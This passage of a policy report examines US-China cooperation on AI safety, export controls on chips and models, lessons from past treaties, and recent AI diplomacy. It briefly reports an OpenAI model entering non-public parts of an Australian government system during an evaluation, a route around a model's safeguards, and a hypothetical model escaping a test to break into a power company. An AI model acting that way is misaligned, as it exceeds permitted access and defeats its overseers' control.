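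Even that partnership became less secure in 2026. The British institute helped test the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its release in June. In September the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). That month the institute also disclosed that nobody outside the United States had access to another Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1.

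The dispute eased in October, when Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he warned that a country that relies on foreign technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

If even Britain has to wait for access to closed American models, a Chinese institute has little hope of testing one before release. But both countries can test open-weight models. A joint test of one could show whether American and Chinese methods produce the same results, though it would leave out the closed models that are most likely to be dangerous.

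### American controls on chips and models

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China with the explicit aim of keeping its lead in AI. The controls do not mention safety research, but some of it needs a lot of compute because the models are so large. A shared cluster that gave Chinese scientists regular use of the best American chips would undermine the controls, particularly since Washington has also moved to stop Chinese firms from renting such chips in third countries.

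American companies' complaints about distillation also make joint testing harder, because a thorough test produces thousands of answers that a Chinese partner could use for training. A company that suspects its partner of copying will want to limit the number of questions or withhold the answers, and either restriction makes the test less informative for the partner.

In June 2026 the US government extended its export controls from chips to particular models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes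 the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

The order did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, mainly by asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could do the same and that people who defend computer systems do it every day. Both descriptions can be true, because someone who can find a flaw to repair can also find one to exploit. By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

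The suspension lasted less than three weeks, but it shows how easily a security rule can stop safety work. Many leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, and while the order was in force, a foreign scientist at Anthropic could not legally have used Fable 5 even to study the weakness that worried the government.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The controls would also protect industries where China is gaining an advantage.

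The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, such as its weights, source code and design. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model is covered if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. In October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth as many operations. Four recent models, including Kimi K3, exceeded the parameter threshold.

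Safety is one of the measures on which a model can rank in the top ten. A Chinese developer of an unusually safe model might therefore need a licence to show foreign colleagues how it made the model safe, even if the model was otherwise unremarkable.

The draft also covers work that many people would count as safety research. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), exporters would need a licence for systems that detect AI-generated media with at least 98 per cent accuracy, and for AI tools that are good at finding flaws in software. The draft would ban the export of another kind of system for checking whether media are genuine, which is used to deal with risks from sending Chinese data abroad. Bucknall and colleagues place methods of identifying AI-generated media under verification, one of the two areas they favour. China may consider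 the same methods sensitive because they help the state to police information, or because anyone who has a detector can practise evading it.

The controls would exclude AI technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Foreigners could still use a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but running it on computers abroad would count as an export. The ministries took comments until 15 November. In the meantime, Chinese organisations have to register exports of any listed technology in advance. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing a model or sharing code within a company.

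### Whether safety research could be exempt

Both countries exempt much published research from export controls. The exemptions cover papers and public software, but collaborators on a joint project usually exchange unfinished work for months before publishing. They may also need access to a closed model, which the exemptions don't provide.

Akin reports that under China's draft, restricted AI technologies may qualify for automatic approval when a Chinese organisation uses them in joint research with overseas resources or in drafting international standards. This could cover many protocols and some verification work, but not the banned technologies. The ministries have not yet published all the details.

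A general exemption for anything called safety research would be a mistake. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would have qualified, and it helped turn language models into successful products. Companies would also have a reason to describe ordinary development as safety work. Governments could instead exempt specific activities, such as drafting incident procedures or testing monitoring equipment on open-weight models. People who want to preserve the American lead might still object that skilled researchers exchange more than their project requires. This is a real danger with researchers whose job is training frontier models, though there is little risk in a project that compares definitions of an incident.

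Sharing evaluations would need closer judgement. An official could let scientists exchange results and statistical methods but require a licence for test questions about weapons or for new ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Telling these apart takes technical knowledge, so the national AI institutes would probably have to advise the export authorities.

The wording of an exemption would matter as much as its scope. NeurIPS organisers briefly excluded far more Chinese institutions than American law required because they linked to the wrong list. Companies also need a practical way to apply an exemption. Anthropic did not try to separate its customers by nationality in June, so a foreign tester with official permission would have lost access along with everyone else. If governments want these testers to keep working during the next emergency, companies will have to set up separate access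 for them beforehand.

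## Why some science-based agreements held and others failed

Collaboration between scientists from rival countries does not ensure that their governments will keep an agreement. Scientists contributed to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Governments have kept weapons out of Antarctica and have almost stopped making the chemicals that damage ozone. But the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the convention that banned it. The agreements differ in how closely researchers had worked together beforehand, how much countries gave up by complying, how well the parties could check on one another, and what happened to countries that stayed out.

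### Antarctica: open inspection where there was little to hide

From July 1957 to December 1958, scientists from more than 60 countries made coordinated observations of the Earth in a project called the International Geophysical Year. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, ran stations in Antarctica. An American meteorologist spent the winter of 1957 at the Soviet base Mirny, and a Soviet colleague spent it at an American base.

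Seven of the twelve countries claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing there. The governments agreed informally that scientific work during the research project would not affect anyone's claim. In December 1959 the same twelve countries signed a treaty that made this arrangement permanent. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), Article IV protects every country's position, including the "basis of claim" that the United States and Russia maintain. The treaty also reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. A December 1959 newspaper report, Papers Past's *Peaceful Purposes Only*, lists a ban on nuclear explosions and radioactive waste south of 60 degrees.

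The Antarctic Treaty gives observers "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas" (FCDO, 1961). They can enter every station and examine ships and aircraft where these unload. The Soviet Union accepted this in 1959, although in the test-ban talks it would accept only a few inspections of its own territory. Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control explains the difference well, since an inspector at a polar weather station learns almost nothing about how to attack the country that runs it.

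Restraint also required very little sacrifice. Neither superpower had a pressing military use for Antarctica, and both avoided an expensive contest there. Countries that stayed out faced no penalty, but they had no vote. A country that joins later gets a vote only by doing substantial research there, as China had by 1985. When some members became interested in minerals, the parties negotiated rules for mining, then abandoned them and banned mining in a 1991 protocol, before anyone had opened a mine.

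Science probably contributed more to this treaty than to most. The research project gave diplomats a working arrangement to copy, and the treaty's article on scientific freedom names the project. Still, the scientists were extending cooperation in a place where their governments had few reasons to compete.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification. Because it bans a purpose instead of listing technologies, it has stayed relevant as biology has advanced. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that the convention never mentions synthetic biology, but that lawyers generally apply such treaties to new techniques. The drawback is that purpose cannot be observed, since the same steel tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb.

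The Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States gave up little by signing, because it had already ended its own programme in 1969. It had done so partly because it had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to copy a cheap alternative to them.

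Soviet leaders saw more value in biological weapons, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, encouraged them by arguing that genetic engineering could produce better ones. In the mid-1970s the government set up Biopreparat, which made medicines in public and developed weapons in secret. At its height the whole weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Evgeny Velikhov, who later let American seismologists into Kazakhstan, was also a vice-president of the academy. Influential scientists can therefore promote either an arms race or an agreement.

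In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the American government to give up biological weapons, found that explanation plausible after discussing it with Soviet doctors. Years of friendly conversation did not settle the question. Meselson and his colleagues settled it after gaining access to the city in 1992, when they mapped the victims' locations and found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

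The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and a Soviet team that included Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, toured American sites that December. Alibek had believed that the United States was secretly making the same weapons. He later recalled that the visit convinced him otherwise, but that his superiors still wanted a report accusing the Americans. He emigrated to the United States in 1992.

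In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a wider series of visits. Western teams went to more Biopreparat sites. In return, Russian teams visited laboratories and factories in the West, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer, and treated old or unused equipment as suspicious. The next stage was to cover military laboratories, but the governments could not agree on the terms. By the mid-1990s the visits had stopped, and outsiders never saw Russia's main military sites for biological research.

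A larger group of countries tried to add a verification protocol to the convention. By 2001 the draft required governments to declare relevant sites, accept some routine visits and allow investigations when another member suspected a violation. The United States rejected it that July. American officials said it would not catch a determined cheat but would expose drug companies' trade secrets and work on defences against germ weapons. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier, but the negotiators never returned to the text.

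The American objection was partly right, because a country can hide a small laboratory and clean it quickly. But UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s showed that inspectors with enough access can find a large programme. They learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium in 1988, far more than its hospitals could use, and could not account for some 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. Tracking the growth medium resembles the proposals to trace AI chips from the factory. It worked in Iraq because the country had lost a war and could not simply send the inspectors home.

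### Montreal: assessments, payments and a ban on trade

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. An international research community already existed by then, but it had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The governments therefore agreed to start by halving CFC use and to revise the limits as the evidence changed.

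Panels of experts report to the parties at least every four years, some on the state of the ozone layer and others on the available substitutes. A government can therefore learn from the same process that a stricter limit is necessary and that industry can meet it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, counts seven times that the parties had adjusted or amended the agreement by 1998. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that 24 countries acted in 1987 and that all members of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol. It also reports that developed countries stopped using CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

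Countries report how much of these gases they produce and trade, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production of it. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

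The problem also lent itself unusually well to agreement. Skin cancer is easy to explain to voters, and *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the benefits of acting exceeded the costs for most countries, and that some influential ones would therefore have acted alone. The companies that made CFCs were well placed to make and sell the replacements. But Barrett thinks the problem looks easy only in hindsight, and credits much of the success to how negotiators dealt with countries that might have stayed out.

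### How a treaty can enforce itself

There is no world government to force countries to join a treaty or comply with it. The economist Barrett therefore asks when a treaty is self-enforcing, meaning that each country is better off joining than staying out, and better off complying than cheating.

Suppose ten identical countries emit a harmful gas. Each time one stops, all ten gain 2 each, but the country that stops also loses 5. Stopping therefore leaves it 3 worse off, whatever the others do. If all ten stopped, each would gain 10 × 2 − 5 = 15. A country that keeps emitting while it benefits from others stopping is free-riding.

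Now suppose some of these countries form a treaty whose members do whatever is best for the group. Two members would not stop emitting, because each would gain 4 and lose 5. Three members would, because each would gain 6 and lose 5. None of the three would leave, since the other two would then start emitting again and the country that left would lose its net gain of 1. A fourth country would not join, because it already gets 6 without stopping and would get only 8 − 5 = 3 as a member. The treaty therefore stays at three members, and the ten countries together get 45 of a possible 150. This is a simple version of the result in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), which finds that such agreements often do little to improve matters.

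A treaty can attract fewer members when the benefits of cooperation are larger. If each country that cuts its emissions brings everyone a benefit of 3 instead of 2, full cooperation would be worth 25 to each, but the treaty stops growing at two members. Two countries would now keep their emissions down even if a third left, so the third faces no punishment for leaving. Barrett argues more generally in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain, because deterring free-riders then requires a punishment too harsh to be credible.

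The Montreal Protocol changed the choice by banning members from trading CFCs, and goods that contain them, with non-members. Suppose that in the original example, each country also gains 2 from such trade with each of its nine partners. The table shows what one country gets in total.

| Other countries in the treaty | Stay out, free trade | Join, free trade | Stay out, trade ban | Join, trade ban |
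|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 15 | 18 | −3 |
| 3 | 24 | 21 | 18 | 9 |
| 5 | 28 | 25 | 18 | 17 |
| 6 | 30 | 27 | 18 | 21 |
| 9 | 36 | 33 | 18 | 33 |

Under free trade, joining the treaty always lowers a country's payoff by 3. The trade ban makes joining worthwhile once six other countries have joined, because most of the country's market is then inside the treaty. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most of the others do.

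The treaty still has to attract its first six members. It can do this by taking effect only when seven countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies early then pays nothing and loses no trade while it waits. If it is the seventh, its total rises from 18 to 21, so ratifying never makes it worse off. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol required at least 11 ratifications, from parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption.

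A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so an outsider may doubt the threat. In the example, nine members who stop trading with the tenth country each lose 2. Barrett argues that members still had a good reason to impose the ban. If an outsider could sell freely to members, factories might move there, which economists call leakage. If leakage cancelled the cuts of two countries, every member would lose 4, so members would be better off imposing the ban and losing 2. Barrett reports that members never had to carry out the threat against an outsider.

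Developing countries had done little to cause the damage and could less easily afford the substitutes, so in 1990 the parties created a fund through which rich countries pay for the changes. By July 2007 it had received $2.27 billion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The payments also made it fairer to threaten countries that stayed out. But they shifted part of the free-riding problem to the rich countries, since someone now had to get them to pay.

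Members used the same threat to deter cheating. When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would miss its targets, other members hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and Barrett reports that this worked. His theory implies that deterring small violations is fairly easy once a treaty can stop countries from leaving, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave like an outsider.

### Why the same formula does not always work

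The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, also rested on regular scientific assessments, but its members had no comparable way to enforce it. The United States stayed out. Canada joined but was about 30 percentage points above its limit by 2005. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by refusing to join the next agreement or by insisting on a generous new limit.

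Trade measures would have been harder to apply to carbon dioxide than to CFCs, because producing almost anything releases some carbon dioxide. Even for CFCs, experts found it impractical to ban goods that were made with them but didn't contain them. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled an embargo on countries outside a climate agreement. The embargo could widen participation, achieve nothing or make matters worse, depending on how much the countries differed.

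Countries find it hard to coordinate on using trade as a threat. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, show that if each country decides separately whether to make trade depend on cooperation, it wants to do so only when enough others do, so nobody can rely on the threat being in place. That is a reason to write the threat into the agreement, as the Montreal Protocol's negotiators did.

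### High compliance can mean an easy promise

Some political scientists have argued that governments comply with nearly all their treaties and seldom need to be threatened. They attribute most lapses to vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or unexpected changes at home, and so recommend help and discussion. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that high compliance is weak evidence that threats are unnecessary, because governments choose which treaties to sign. They may comply without threats only because they sign treaties that demand little of them.

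One measure of an agreement's depth is how far it requires a country to depart from what it would have done anyway. In one model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. An agreement to cut them by 5 per cent holds if each side answers cheating with two periods of retaliation. A deeper cut increases the reward for cheating faster than the benefit of complying, so enforcing it requires longer retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

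The history of arms control partly fits this argument. The second Soviet-American strategic arms treaty, signed in 1979, required fewer launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Later agreements are the obvious counterexamples, because they cut arsenals steeply without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing by then, so the old plans no longer show what its government would have built. Their answer is reasonable, but it also lets them explain away the best evidence against their view.

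They consider the Montreal Protocol shallow too, because most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. Barrett had also written in 1994 that the protocol might have added little to what countries would have done alone. The criticism seems right for the rich countries that acted first, but it applies less well to the complete phase-out and to the countries that joined after the fund was created. The protocol's commitments were probably easy to meet at first and became demanding later, with the trade threat in place from the start.

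Two other cases show how enforcement affects compliance. After the naval treaty of 1922, Japan, Italy and the United States all built some ships above the agreed size. Other countries could count the ships but not easily weigh them, and the American government did little even about violations it knew of. Early limits on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea also failed, with discharges at 3 to 30 times the legal amount. From 1978 governments instead required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. An inspector in port could see whether a ship had them, and detaining a ship cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Shipowners complied almost perfectly, although the tanks left less room for cargo.

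### What treaties achieve on average

Individual cases can be picked to suit an argument, so a statistical comparison is a useful check. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall.

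For those other subjects, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only choice in a treaty's design that showed any promise. Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports that procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This suggests that inspecting AI developers may not be enough by itself, because a government can discover cheating and then do nothing, as the United States often did with Japan's ships. Even in Gan's model of an AI pause, monitoring deters cheating only because a response follows.

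The findings deserve caution, partly because the review covered only treaties between three or more countries. That leaves out the Soviet-American arms agreements and would leave out a deal between Washington and Beijing. It is also very hard to measure a war or an arms race that did not happen. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied some treaties rigorously enough to show a benefit.

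Countries that sign a treaty may also differ from those that don't. The UN convention on children's rights appeared to increase child labour, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic reward. Treaties also seemed to have larger effects around signing than after they took legal force. The researchers attribute this to the social pressure of negotiating. Another explanation, suggested by Downs and colleagues' argument, is that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

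Smaller groups of negotiators tended to produce more effective treaties, though the evidence is only suggestive. Seeking consensus among many countries may weaken a treaty's terms. Talks can also fail, as those on a treaty to limit plastic pollution did for the second time in August 2025, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*.

Another reason to expect more from a small group is theoretical. Two patient rivals who expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain any level of cooperation that benefits both, because each can respond to cheating by no longer cooperating. Barrett finds that this may fail with three or more countries, because those that should punish a cheat may prefer to renegotiate. The United States and China could sustain cooperation as a pair, but only if their rivalry continues. If a secret advance in AI could give one of them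 permanent control, the other might have no later chance to retaliate.

### Joint projects that restrain nobody

Rivals have also worked together on very large machines. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The idea goes back to a 1985 meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev. Each member makes components and has a right to the results. On the International Space Station, the American and Russian sections depend on each other for power and propulsion, and the partners kept working together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

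These projects show that rivals can share costs and technical work for decades. They are much weaker evidence about whether rivals would accept a limit. No member of ITER has promised to stop its own fusion research, and a partner that falls behind on its share delays the machine but does not gain a secret advantage. Membership can also be selective. China never joined the International Space Station and built its own station, and a 2011 American law restricts NASA's dealings with China.

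### Where AI resembles these cases

| Agreement | Research ties beforehand | Cost of restraint | Checking | Consequence of staying out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Strong, through a joint research year | Low | Open access to every station | No vote | Has held since 1961 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Scientists had contacts, but weapons work was secret | Low for the United States, higher for the Soviet Union | None in the treaty | None | Soviet Union cheated on a large scale |
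| Montreal Protocol | Strong | Moderate, and falling as substitutes improved | National reports and measurements of the air | Loss of trade | Near-complete phase-out of CFCs |
| Soviet-American nuclear test limits | Weak at first, then joint measurement | Modest | Seismology, later on-site measurement | Not relevant with two parties | Observed, but ratified only in 1990 |
| ITER and the space station | Strong | None, since members accept no limit | Partners see the shared work | No share in the project | Cooperation has lasted |

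The biggest difference between AI and Antarctica is that both governments would have to give up more to limit AI, which they already regard as vital to their economies and armed forces. A data centre also contains far more secrets than a polar station. But the parties banned mining in Antarctica before any company had a mine there to protect, and rivals could similarly rule out some uses of AI before either has invested in them.

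Biological weapons are technically the closest case to AI. Civilian and military work use the same skills and equipment, and private companies own many of the relevant sites and have secrets they want to keep from a rival's inspectors. A shared scientific view of the danger did not prevent cheating. Frontier AI is easier to check in one respect, because it relies on large data centres and a weapons laboratory can be much smaller, though better algorithms are reducing that advantage. But cheating may bring a greater benefit with AI, since the United States thought it could do without germ weapons and does not think it can do without AI.

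The Montreal Protocol is the best model for dealing with countries outside the agreement. A few companies make the essential chips, much as a few chemical companies made most CFCs. If the United States and China limited development, some of the work might move to third countries, and both would have a reason to deny chips or cloud services to countries that hadn't joined. They could also offer access as a reward for joining. *Earth stewardship* describes a similar proposal by the economist William Nordhaus for climate agreements, in which members give one another trade benefits that outsiders don't get.

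The trade threat is much weaker between the two main rivals. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it cannot threaten to take them away, although it could offer to sell them in return for compliance. China can also retaliate against American trade measures in a way that few countries could in a dispute over CFCs.

The largest difference between AI and the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol is that powerful AI has no substitute. A refrigerator cools just as well with a different gas, so countries gave up CFCs and kept the benefit. A government that gives up a more powerful AI system loses whatever that system could have done for it. Safety research could narrow the difference if it found ways to build equally capable systems at much lower risk. Developers would then have a commercial reason to switch, as CFC makers did when they had replacements to sell.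 A joint laboratory modeled on ITER could do some of this research without either country accepting a limit first.

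## What governments have agreed on AI so far

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to set up a line for warning each other about incidents and, by one American official's account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. No AI agreement that includes both countries is legally binding, and none limits what developers may build. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but China did not sign it. The value of the other agreements depends on how precisely they state what governments must do, who joined, and whether anyone could tell if a government ignored them.

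### The AI summits

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious harm. The declaration set no risk threshold and required no tests. In Seoul the following May, ministers issued a statement with plans for shared testing datasets and common guidelines, but China did not sign it.

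In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned the meeting against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration of general aims and voluntary projects.

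The first and last of these four texts are the only ones that both Washington and Beijing have signed, and neither obliges them to do anything specific. China did not sign the Seoul text, the most concrete of the four. But four cases are too few to show that precise wording deters countries from signing, and the Paris text, which only one of the two signed, was also vague.

### The talks of 2024

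American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but reached no agreement. Yang Tao of the Chinese Foreign Ministry chaired the talks with Seth Center of the US State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published China's account of the meeting.

The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw them partly as a way to stabilise relations with Washington, much like earlier talks on climate. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing national security risks. That August, after China's senior diplomat Wang Yi met the American national security adviser in Beijing, China indicated there would be a second round, according to Geopolitechs'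 *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). The Biden administration left office without holding one.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. It doesn't specify whether AI may detect an attack or recommend a response, and neither government offered the other a way to check that it was complying. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described the statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

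### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi agreed to new government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government issued no matching statement, which Asia Society took as an early sign that the two governments were unequally prepared.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the talks with China would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, and could begin within four to eight weeks. Quartz (2026) reported that by late July the two governments had not settled who would attend or what they would discuss. A source said that China wanted technical talks this time instead of political ones.

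The first exchanges were informal. At two meetings of ministers from large economies around the start of September, Bessent had limited exchanges on AI with Chinese counterparts, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios met China's science minister, according to Domino Theory. AI came up again on 20 September, during trade talks in New York between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence, without details.

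Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own text a day later. Both documents announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents, so the two governments' accounts agree on these commitments.

The American and Chinese texts differ in small ways. The United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while China promised it "in November". The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*,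 still uses the term AI.

Other parts of the summit appear mainly in Chinese accounts. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. According to CBS News, the Chinese Foreign Ministry also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. That memorandum might matter more than the AI channel if a military system caused an incident.

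Earlier that month, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank Center for American Progress, had proposed five results for the talks: an emergency line, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on slowing development, a promise to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents about losing control of it. Only the emergency line clearly came about. The dialogue could take on the working group's job, but neither government has said it will discuss slowing development.

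### Whether the incident channel works

By early December 2026, neither government seemed to have announced that the channel was operating. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff it, what each side had to report, or what should happen after a warning. It is unclear whether the exchange due in November was held separately; it may have been part of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

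Bessent gave the fullest description of the channel in a speech on 10 November, saying that each government would alert the other to serious incidents. He expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary mentions neither subject, so they remain American expectations rather than agreed topics.

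The word "serious" is open to interpretation. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Whether this counts as serious depends on whether the governments include near misses. Any warning sent through the channel would have gone to Beijing rather than to the Australian government.

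A duty to report incidents involving a country's own models would also be hard to apply to Chinese open-weight models, which Bessent blames for AI-based attacks. Criminals can download these models and run them on their own computers, so the developer may never learn of an attack and would then be unable to report it. The governments could limit the duty to systems that a company still controls, but this would leave out many of the attacks that worry Washington.

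The strongest argument for the channel is that it could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers, and a quick explanation could stop them from retaliating. But the developer would first have to notice the escape and tell its government. An American official would then have to judge it serious enough to report, and a Chinese official would have to receive the message and believe it. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack unless both shared criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond.

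Experience with military hotlines is discouraging because China twice refused contact with the United States when relations were tense and communication was most useful. It cancelled regular maritime safety meetings with the US military in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

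In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren nevertheless take the maritime meetings as a model. They find that such talks can last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. They recommend a standing dialogue on AI risks and incidents, which, unlike a telephone line alone, would let officials agree on procedures before a crisis.

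### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement is therefore much less certain than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments published.

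Bessent also described the understanding in more than one way. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". If a commander ordered an offensive and the drones then chose their own targets, that would keep the second promise but arguably break the first.

Trump gave reporters a vaguer account, saying the leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and the White House did not respond to a request for details (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Global Times carried Xi's general call for human control, but it does not mention the armed forces, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's account.

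American and Chinese military plans suggest that only the narrower promise is realistic. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand American forces' use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster and act before an enemy does. He thinks commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on AI's recommendations unless their governments define which decisions a human must make. Neither government has published a list of such decisions.

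### Two proposals for the G20

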